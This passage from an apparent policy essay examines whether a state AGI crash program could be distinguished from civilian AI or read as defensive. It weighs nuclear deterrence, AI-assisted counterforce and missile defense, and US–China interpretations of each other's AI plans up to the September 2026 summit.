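All these signs are better evidence of scale than of purpose, and outsiders' estimates of scale may also be wrong. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation the company used in training.

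McCandlish made the statement on December 4, and it reached Chinese readers the next day. He also said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms as well as more computing power, and he acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's training figures had a downside. The big labs usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, which makes secrecy even less useful as a sign of military intent.

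Some outsiders revised their estimates quickly. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the statement bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One commenter cut his estimate of the computing power behind an earlier group of Claude models from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. He added that because the statement covered only "most" models, the company's strongest ones could have used more.

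An intelligence service could count a state program's buildings correctly and still overestimate how much training went on inside them. It might also underestimate how much capability the program got from a given amount of computing. If strong models need less computing than outsiders assumed, a smaller and less visible project could build one. Rivals would then be less reassured by the absence of a giant data center, and they would find it harder to believe a government that truthfully described its program as modest.

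A single total for all of a model's training can also make the model look weaker than it is. Epoch AI estimates that teaching OpenAI's o1 model to reason took less than a tenth of the computing used for the initial training of GPT-4o, an earlier model. Yet each calculation spent on this training brought a far larger improvement than each one spent on initial training.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to publish another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses the information in text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), notes that this measure does not depend on the later training that teaches a model to do things like write code. Pretraining loss would help a rival judge how strong a model was likely to be, but not whether its owner meant to use it to design medicines or to hunt submarines.

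### How protection can threaten a rival

Even if a government could prove that it would use AGI only for protection, a nuclear-armed rival might still feel threatened, because its safety depends on being able to retaliate against anyone who attacks it. Jervis argued that nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of offense and defense, so that missiles that can only retaliate against cities help keep the peace, while a system that protects cities counts as offensive.

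A missile defense can be much more valuable to a state that attacks first than to one that waits. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear warheads, and a state uses AI to build a defense that can stop 30 of them. If the rival launches everything, 270 warheads get through and the defense is nearly worthless. But if the state strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the rival's warheads, only 30 remain, and the defense could in principle stop them all. The state may not intend to attack, but the rival has to plan for the possibility, as Soviet leaders did when Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative.

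In the 1970s some arms controllers opposed missile defenses around cities but favored them around missile silos, because protecting silos preserves the ability to retaliate. A government could choose to use AI only to defend silos, but a rival would then want to know how quickly it could extend the system to cities.

Cyber defense is a less familiar case. A government might use AGI to find and repair flaws in the software that runs its power grid and its armed forces. Some of that software will also be used abroad. When the government repairs its own copies, the flaws remain in everyone else's, possibly including those in the rival's radar or command networks. The government then knows how to break into those copies, whether or not it wanted to. If the rival's leaders doubt that an order to retaliate would reach their missiles, their deterrent is weaker even though every missile still works.

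A state could skip such searches and only make its own data centers harder to attack. This could still worry a rival that was counting on sabotage to stop a bid for dominance, as MAIM proposes. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. He doesn't think the conflict is always severe, since most measures that protect AI facilities give a state little power to attack others. He also thinks it is plainly desirable to be able to identify who was behind a cyberattack. A government that wanted to look defensive could spend heavily on measures like these, but they would not reveal what the program was for.

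### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

*The Manhattan Trap* offers the most optimistic view of distinguishability. Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, but they argue that a project to build superintelligence would be different. With current methods, it would need the very largest data centers, full of specialized chips, and satellites could detect their construction. The economy would not depend on the project until it succeeded. Inspectors would also learn little about other military systems if the state kept its training machines away from the computers that run military AI. On this account, the project would avoid both problems that put a technology in the dead zone.

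When a summary of the paper appeared online, one reader objected that economically useful AI would develop gradually into superintelligence, as systems improved at many tasks and helped more and more with building their successors. There would then be no obvious point at which ordinary commercial work became a superintelligence project. Another reader noted that the Manhattan Project's intermediate results did not spread through the economy during the project, but that a state AI project would probably produce useful systems for businesses and the armed forces along the way. That would make the project much more integrated than Katzke and Futerman assume.

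A third reader doubted that the project would have to be large, citing DeepSeek's success with limited hardware. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduced its scale. Anthropic's figures are evidence that algorithms have already changed how much computing an advanced model needs, but not that superintelligence would need little computing. The commenter who halved his estimate still expected Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, some 15 times the level that most of its 2026 models stayed below.

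A government could try to solve the problem by treating any project above a set computing limit as a superintelligence project, but the right limit would keep moving. According to IT之家, Anthropic once described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ because the higher threshold might miss some powerful models. A lower limit catches more of the dangerous projects, but also more of the ordinary commercial ones.

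The objections weaken the claim but do not refute it. As Simon said of weapons, some cases can be clear even when the line is blurred. A closed government site with more chips than any company and no customers would look unusual even if AI improved smoothly. A declared crash program would be the clearest case, because the government would have announced what it was building.

Even if rivals could recognize the project, they would still not know its purpose. This isn't a problem for Katzke and Futerman's proposal that states agree not to build superintelligence, because inspectors enforcing a ban would not have to judge anyone's motives. But if a government went ahead and wanted to reassure its rivals, a project that was easy to distinguish from commercial AI could make things worse, because rivals would be sure that it existed but no surer that it was defensive.

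### Making military systems identifiable

Vaynman and Volpe think governments could choose to make some military AI easier to recognize. Long-range rockets provide a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers launched missiles and civilian spacecraft from similar sites. They later moved their missiles into silos to protect them from attack. This also made missiles much easier to tell apart from spacecraft, although nobody had planned it to help arms control.

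Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on common standards for weapons that use AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or stay on networks cut off from civilian ones. The members could also require these systems to make decisions in a way that people can follow and auditors can check. Other states would have to accept the standards to buy advanced military AI from the members.

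Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments are major customers and could refuse to buy systems that did not meet the standards. The American chemical industry had a similar incentive to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost companies $600 million a year.

The proposal would help less with a crash program. A mark can show that a system is military, but a state that wanted to cheat would leave it off, so a missing mark would not prove that a system is civilian. The standards also apply to weapons that contain AI, while a general model could plan a military campaign without being part of any weapon.

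Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan requires that no state could keep a secret lead for long, and that the first to build AGI could not gain an advantage massive enough to eliminate its adversaries. If either condition failed, the incentive to cheat might be too strong for anyone to sign. A rival alarmed by a crash program would probably believe that both had failed. The plan looks more workable for drones and missiles, where a short lead in AI would be less likely to decide a war.

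## Whether AGI could bring dominance over a nuclear-armed rival

Some supporters of a crash program expect that the first state to build AGI will be able to eliminate its adversaries. Vaynman and Volpe's plan assumes it will not. The dispute is mostly about nuclear weapons. The United States and China can each devastate the other's cities without first defeating its army, so AGI would give one of them dominance only if it removed the other's ability to do this or made that ability irrelevant.

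### The case for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact, perhaps with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent as well. The paper argues that sole possession of superintelligence could bring such a monopoly by speeding up all later military research, and it compares the winner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner claims that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. That would also require a strategic monopoly, because without one, other states could still destroy its cities.

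Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, of the research organization RAND, are more cautious. They list the sudden appearance of "decisive wonder weapons" as one of five hard problems that AGI could create for national security. In March 2025, Mitre gave the Senate Armed Services Committee an example, which he presented as a possibility to plan for (The Washington Times, 2025). AGI might become so good at finding flaws in an enemy's cyber defenses that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to hit back in cyberspace. Even then, the enemy might still have its nuclear missiles.

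Fearon thinks AGI is very unlikely to give a state dominance over a nuclear-armed rival. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's armed forces. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade and has not been able to make the Kim regime give up its weapons.

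Fearon compares wars before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. It can do so only while it has a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and then destroy the attacker's cities.

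### Finding and destroying the weapons

Strategists call an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear forces a "splendid first strike". The attacker would have to hit silos, submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same time. Silos are easy to find but hard to destroy. Submarines and mobile launchers are easy to destroy once found, and AI could help most with finding them.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers in a March 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. An AI system could combine sonar with readings of magnetic disturbances and satellite images of the faint wakes that submarines leave. It could also learn to recognize mobile launchers from pictures of military parades, then look for them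 in far more satellite data than human analysts can search. It would not need each launcher's exact position. Unclassified studies mostly assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area would reduce the number of warheads required.

Submarines are harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can also make the search harder cheaply and without advanced AI, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, hanging nets over roads and building dummy launchers. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake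 Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

He adds that an AI cannot find information that does not exist. If a commander chooses between routes by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot learn the choice before the order goes out, however intelligent it is.

His main objection is that thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work the first time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, each attack would need about a 99.99 percent chance of success. Real failures would not be independent, because a decoy that fooled the attacker's AI in one place might fool it everywhere.

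The attacker could not find such a weakness through a realistic test, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against an enemy who is trying to stop it. Engineers, by contrast, can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day. AGI might build better simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether their forecasts were better or just misleading.

The game-theory paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worth attempting:

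V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the initial cost. Suppose D is 1,000 units and I is 1. With a 90 percent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth about 112 units to justify the attack. With a 99 percent chance, it would have to be worth about 11. A leader who placed a very high value on permanent dominance might therefore attack without being nearly certain of success. The paper assumes that the nuclear calculation does not carry over to an AGI race, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and face no credible second strike. Fearon argues against that assumption.

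### Geist on the limits of computation

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a more technical case in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Lin's (2025) review, Geist doubts that computers can give commanders a complete picture of a battlefield. One main reason is that data may be wrong or planted by the enemy. To decide which data to ignore, a computer needs a theory that the data alone cannot supply.

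The other reason is computational complexity, or how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. More sensors can rule out false pictures of the battlefield, but they also give the computer more information to reconcile, and that work can grow faster than the available computing power. A calculation that would eventually find every submarine might therefore take too long to be useful in an attack.

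Lin points out that this result applies to the worst possible case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and an approximate answer often takes much less work than a perfect one. Geist's argument therefore doesn't show that AI would be useless for finding submarines. His argument is stronger when applied to a disarming strike, because the attacker needs a nearly perfect answer and the defender would try to create the worst case. Winter-Levy thinks the search is very hard but hesitates to call it computationally impossible.

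Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. According to Insight Turkey's review, he describes "fog-of-war machines" that would use fake signals, manipulated images and objects built to fool an enemy's AI. The techniques that might find a submarine would also be the best for hiding it. The defender can test its decoys against its own submarines, while the attacker has to guess what the defender has done.

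### Would a nearly disarming strike be enough?

Much of the skeptical case assumes that an attacker must destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says that most academic specialists accept this, because even 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. But American governments have long believed in damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that an enemy will take American threats more seriously if it knows the United States could limit its losses.

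If the damage-limitation view is right, AI could give a state a large advantage in a crisis long before it made a splendid first strike possible. That state could bid higher in Fearon's auction because it would expect to lose less. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve the odds of a first strike against forces as now deployed. He expects the threatened state to respond by protecting its forces better, and admits the resulting arms race could be dangerous.

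### Stopping missiles and silencing commanders

A near-perfect missile defense would achieve the same result without destroying the enemy's weapons on the ground. It would have to track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, all within half an hour. AI could help with prediction and sorting. But a rival that knew its missile tests were being watched could alter them to mislead an AI trained on them. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that the United States could spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

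The weaker state could add decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors, or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also use other weapons instead of missiles. Russia, for example, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, just as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to strike its airfields. Hidden bombs would be a terrible basis for peace, since their discovery could start a war, but they show how hard it would be to make a country invulnerable.

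An attacker might instead stop launch orders from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way AI might help with this, and also the most uncertain. The American command system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

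Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from outside networks more rigorously and relying on strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. An attacker would also struggle to test its malware, because trying it on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after its leaders were dead, though accounts differ on how automatic it was.

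Fearon concedes he has no good answer to the possibility that AGI could brainwash or extort the people in charge. He suspects nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

### New weapons and faster growth

Some of the feared weapons may be ones nobody has imagined. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls these "unknown unknowns", and a list of countermeasures cannot rule them out. Fearon objects to assuming that AGI could do anything physics allows. On that assumption, no policy could offer protection, and nobody could safely trust even their own government with AGI. For weapons that people can specify, he expects delays between the idea and its use, since even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, supplies and soldiers who know how to use it.

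New weapons could still matter a great deal below the nuclear threshold. Fearon accepts that they might help a state seize territory that its rival does not consider vital. For example, China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States could respond by hiding and dispersing its conventional missiles, much as it would nuclear ones. Overall, Fearon guesses that AGI would favor defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground.

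Economic growth could bring dominance more slowly. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI agents turn capital into labor, so national power would come to depend on how many advanced chips a country had. But the United States and South Korea together already have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight, according to Winter-Levy, yet they have little success coercing it on matters it cares about. A state that fell behind economically could preserve its independence with a modest nuclear force, as long as that force could survive an attack.

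A nuclear-armed rival could still lose allies, markets and influence. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Fearon's argument is mainly about conquest and coercion over vital interests, so a rival could accept it fully and still expect an American AGI monopoly to do lasting harm. That fear would be a weaker reason to risk war than fear for the state's survival.

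### Whether the weaker state could keep up

Nearly all of these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. If it does, there could be "windows of vulnerability" in which a normally secure force is exposed. The US Navy had some success tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the Soviets were slow to make them quieter, but the Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all.

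*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly accelerated science, an enemy might find weaknesses faster than a navy could replace its ships. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. The defender might not notice a breakthrough in analyzing existing intelligence, since it would require no new satellites or sensors. But the attacker would also need time to test the system, change its war plans and persuade its leaders to trust the results.

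Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a rival's countermeasures may not stay cheaper than the weapons they defeat. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't win a spending contest. It could win if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The country leading in AI could then afford satellite constellations to search for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

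By Pimpale's own figures, research and development account for 28 to 48 percent of spending at two American rocket companies, and administration for another 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to producing and operating what they sell. Even if AI reduced the first two categories to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production to become about 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale argues that cheaper engineering would bring some of this reduction, because a satellite component that sells for more than $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

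The argument also depends on one state having much stronger AI than its rival. A rival with somewhat weaker AI would get cheaper decoys and missiles too, and it could see the new satellites being launched. Even so, Pimpale's case is harder to dismiss than a claim about one perfect weapon, because it depends on one state keeping a large industrial lead for years rather than on a discovery that overturns physics.

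### When a false belief is enough

Mueller argues that, for deterrence, decision-makers' beliefs about AI matter more than its actual pace or effects. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a disarming capability has the same motive to attack as one that is right. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly notes that the mere impression that an enemy can locate one's nuclear forces might undermine deterrence.

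This restores only part of the argument that rivals would react dangerously. Leaders who doubted AGI's power would not be alarmed, and leaders who believed in it could still trust their own deterrent. Any government could reason as Fearon does, and a country's submarine commanders know much more about their boats than foreign analysts do. A worried government could also build more decoys instead of attacking. The false belief would be as dangerous as Mueller fears only if leaders were convinced that AGI was close, that it could defeat their particular forces and that they had no time to adapt. Determining whether Chinese leaders think anything like this requires evidence from China, not technical arguments.

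Even if Chinese leaders were confident that their submarines were safe, they could still fear that Washington believed otherwise. Lalwani expects that a president would have doubts if an AI system reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does and become less likely to catch its mistakes. This kind of error would be most dangerous in a crisis. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about two frightened governments each expecting the other to strike first.

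Progress in 2026 has made some of these beliefs more reasonable, and leaders have much less reason to dismiss AGI as science fiction than they did a few years ago. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering, and suggest that this may be an early stage of AI improving itself. Pimpale points to OpenAI's discoveries in mathematics and physics, and to the software flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

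These successes make cyberattacks and faster weapons design more credible routes to dominance, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could guarantee a disarming strike. That is because nobody can check a claim to have found every Chinese submarine the way people or computers can check a mathematical proof, or a programmer can confirm a software flaw. Even Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, though it might confuse or delay them.

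Mueller advises the country that leads in AI to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has little influence over such claims compared with companies trying to attract investors. A declared crash program would make his advice harder to follow, because its supporters would have to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars quickly by telling the public that AGI could be decisive, and rivals would hear them.

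## How Beijing and Washington have read each other's AI plans

Chinese officials have listened to years of American speeches about winning the AI race, and American analysts have studied Chinese state plans and military contracts. Their interpretations are the best evidence available of how each side would read a declared crash program.

Xi Jinping's intelligence assessments are secret, so outsiders depend on public sources of varying quality. A foreign ministry spokesperson gives the position that Beijing wants foreigners to hear, and state newspapers defend it. Chinese military publications are probably closer to internal opinion, but the researchers who write them do not make policy. Western analysts also bring their own expectations to these sources.

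### Chinese reactions to American plans

Chinese leaders' reactions are least documented for the American steps that most resembled a crash program. Little evidence has surfaced of how they read the congressional commission's call in 2024 for a Manhattan Project-like program, or the Genesis Mission a year later. They may have stayed quiet because they saw only a recommendation that Congress was free to ignore and a program to speed up science, or because they were alarmed and saw no advantage in showing it.

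There is more evidence on the language of dominance. Besides issuing orders on the subject, the Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an August editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, argued that the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had strengthened a growing realization that American dominance was "no longer assured", and that American politicians found it easier to cast China as a malign actor than to face a strong competitor. It also pointed to a contradiction: Washington describes Chinese AI as dangerous, but its new voluntary testing scheme exempts Chinese open-weight models, which American companies can download and build on.

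The China Daily editorial describes American dominance as a commercial and technical lead that is slipping away, and the United States as a nervous leader rather than a state on the verge of supremacy. This is some evidence that Beijing does not hear every mention of dominance as a threat to its survival. The evidence is weak because China Daily publishes in English for foreign readers, and Chinese leaders would be unlikely to admit there that they feared an American breakthrough.

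Beijing's response to the allied supply-chain pact was milder still. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether an AI agreement between the United States and nine other countries would affect the meeting. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. About the meeting, she said only that the two sides were in touch. Chinese coverage differed on what the ten countries had signed. In Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), the reporter calls it a declaration, which would normally bind its signatories less than an agreement.

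Mao complained about exclusion and did not mention the military balance. Since she presented this as China's long-standing view, her words are weak evidence of how Beijing judged this pact. Beijing's actions are slightly more informative. On the same Monday, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent, but the summit still went ahead. If Beijing had seen these measures as part of a bid for permanent supremacy, it might have reacted more strongly, although it would also have wanted to keep relations calm if it needed time to catch up.

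### What Chinese military researchers saw in AlphaGo

The most systematic study of how China interpreted an AI development concerns AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the world's leading player, Ke Jie, a year later at a summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Lawfare reported soon afterwards that Ke was "shocked", partly because some of AlphaGo's moves would never happen in a game between people.

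In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, Xiao studies how governments judge one another's technological strength from what companies do. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used the synthetic control method to estimate how AlphaGo affected Chinese military research on AI. The method estimates what would have happened without an event by combining other data series that the event should not have affected, weighted so that the combination closely follows the real series up to the event. Any gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. To use invented numbers, if the combination implied 200 military papers on AI in a given year and Chinese researchers actually published 300, the method would attribute the extra 100 to AlphaGo.

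Xiao found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in AI publications by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and calls it a "Sputnik moment" for China. Xiao also examined the text of the publications and concluded that military researchers had treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power. DeepMind is based in London, although an American company owns it. The researchers apparently disregarded both its location and the difference between a company and a state.

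This is better evidence than an editorial, because the researchers were not addressing foreigners and Xiao compared their output with an estimate of what they would otherwise have written. But some of the later increase may reflect the national AI plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017, the year after AlphaGo's first famous victory. The plan would have encouraged military research on AI in any case, though its effect can't be fully separated from AlphaGo's if AlphaGo helped bring it about. Another weakness is that researchers everywhere write about whatever attracts funding.

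The study measures how Chinese researchers reacted to American capability, not what they thought of American intentions. They could have been deeply impressed by AlphaGo without believing that Washington meant to dominate them. The response Xiao measured was more research, so alarm at a rival's progress led, at least at first, to an effort to catch up. But AlphaGo could not threaten anyone's nuclear forces, so the case is weak evidence of what the same institutions would do if they thought they had no time to catch up.

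### Whether Chinese leaders expect AGI to be decisive

Some Chinese military writers take AGI seriously. On January 21, 2025, PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. The newspaper's editors check its contents against military and party positions, according to the article's English translator, so the subject was at least acceptable. But the article ran on page 7 in the military forum, a discussion section whose essays do not establish doctrine. It was also not a reply to Stargate, which Trump announced later the same day.

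Most of what outsiders know about Chinese military AI concerns more immediate uses. PLA experts hope to build the Chinese model DeepSeek into the military's command, communications, intelligence and surveillance systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. They praise it for needing less computing power and for running on Chinese processors that are less advanced than the best foreign ones. These priorities suggest that the PLA wants useful software and independence from Western suppliers, but not that it expects one breakthrough to settle the military balance.

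Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the government as a whole. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say that China does not obviously talk or behave, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies.

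Two aspects of Chinese behavior suggest that Beijing is not putting the race to AGI above everything else. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their strongest models, which a government expecting the first AGI to bring supremacy would have good reason to forbid. Chinese buyers have also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that American rules allow them to buy, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, but a state that put AGI first would probably buy every chip it could get. However, Bessent had a political interest in suggesting that American controls were doing China little good, and the new restrictions on rented computing power imply that Washington thought Chinese customers were getting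 advanced chips in other ways.

Rendall and colleagues themselves point readers to evidence on the other side, an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". They cite the newsletter ChinaTalk's discussion of whether China is racing to AGI as support for their view, while Patell and Guest cite it to show that some people outside the United States want to build very powerful AI. Both can be right, since a Chinese company may aim for AGI while its government mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals. An American who regards Chinese companies as arms of the state would miss this difference, much as the PLA researchers did with DeepMind.

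Chinese leaders treat AI as important to national power, and some people in the military are thinking about AGI, but no public evidence shows that Xi expects AGI soon or believes it would give anyone a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

### How Americans have inferred Chinese aims

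American readings of China rely heavily on official plans. China Brief (2025), a Jamestown Foundation journal, traces Beijing's interest in general intelligence to the State Council's plan of July 2017, which called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". According to the journal, this phrase made generalizable intelligence a core research target. In October 2018 Xi held a Politburo study session on AI, which China Brief describes as one of the first times the top leadership explicitly treated AI as a lever of national power.

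The Politburo session is good evidence that Xi considers AI strategically important. The phrase from the 2017 plan is much weaker evidence that China was aiming for AGI. In machine learning, a system generalizes well if it works on cases not in its training data, and the designers of a program that reads X-rays want that too. The phrase may have referred to something more ambitious, but a reader would need other evidence to know. As Jervis would predict, an analyst who already believed that China was racing would find the ambitious interpretation natural.

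The link between Chinese companies and the armed forces is firmer evidence for a narrower claim, that China wants AI for military use. Beijing's military-civil fusion strategy encourages the PLA and state-owned arms makers to work more closely with civilian firms. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou conclude in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* that AI is central to China's plan to outmatch rivals in future conflicts. Reuters reviewed two years of Chinese patents, tenders and research papers and found that the PLA and related bodies were looking for ways to analyze satellite and drone images quickly and to improve military planning.

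Even this evidence often shows what the PLA wants rather than what it has. In November 2024, for example, the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them, according to the Taipei Times (2025), although Chinese state media had already shown armed robot dogs in military drills. Robot dogs and faster image analysis would matter in a war over Taiwan, but they do not indicate that China is trying to build a system that could dominate the United States.

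A Chinese analyst could make much the same case against Washington, citing the Pentagon's contracts with American AI companies and Anthropic's work with the nuclear weapons agency. The American inference has a somewhat better basis, because military-civil fusion is declared policy in China and companies there have less freedom to refuse. But both countries' armed forces have close ties to AI companies, so an observer can't tell from those ties alone which government, if either, is seeking dominance.

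The commission's call in November 2024 for a program to race to AGI went further than this kind of evidence supported. The journalist Garrison Lovely accused "China hawks" of "manufacturing an AI arms race" in the title of a critique published that month. Rendall and colleagues compare the situation to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat.

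American politicians have sometimes inferred Chinese intentions from almost no evidence. In 2026 many American towns opposed new data centers, and a theory spread that Beijing was behind the opposition. Kevin O'Leary, an investor and a regular guest on Fox News, alleged that Chinese money was funding opponents in Utah. China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in the story, reported that he later admitted he had no evidence and that the network apologized on air. Trump also blamed China for the anger, according to a South China Morning Post headline from September. Jervis described a tendency to see other states as more coordinated than they are, and some Americans went further by seeing Chinese coordination in their own neighbors' complaints.

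Misreadings of this kind can provoke the behavior they predict. In another paper, Xiao argues that states tend to impose economic sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear, not when it is greatest. On this account, Washington introduced semiconductor controls because China was approaching technological independence, so China's attempt to become self-sufficient brought on the pressure it was meant to escape. Bessent's description of the latest curbs only partly fits the theory. He thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, which would leave American leverage intact, but the small number of H200 orders suggests that some of it is already gone.

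### The September 2026 summit

The two governments made their most direct attempt to limit such misreadings during Xi's state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Bessent later said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

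Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. It is not clear when either side would use it. The White House did not define an incident, although American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the public still did not know in mid-November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

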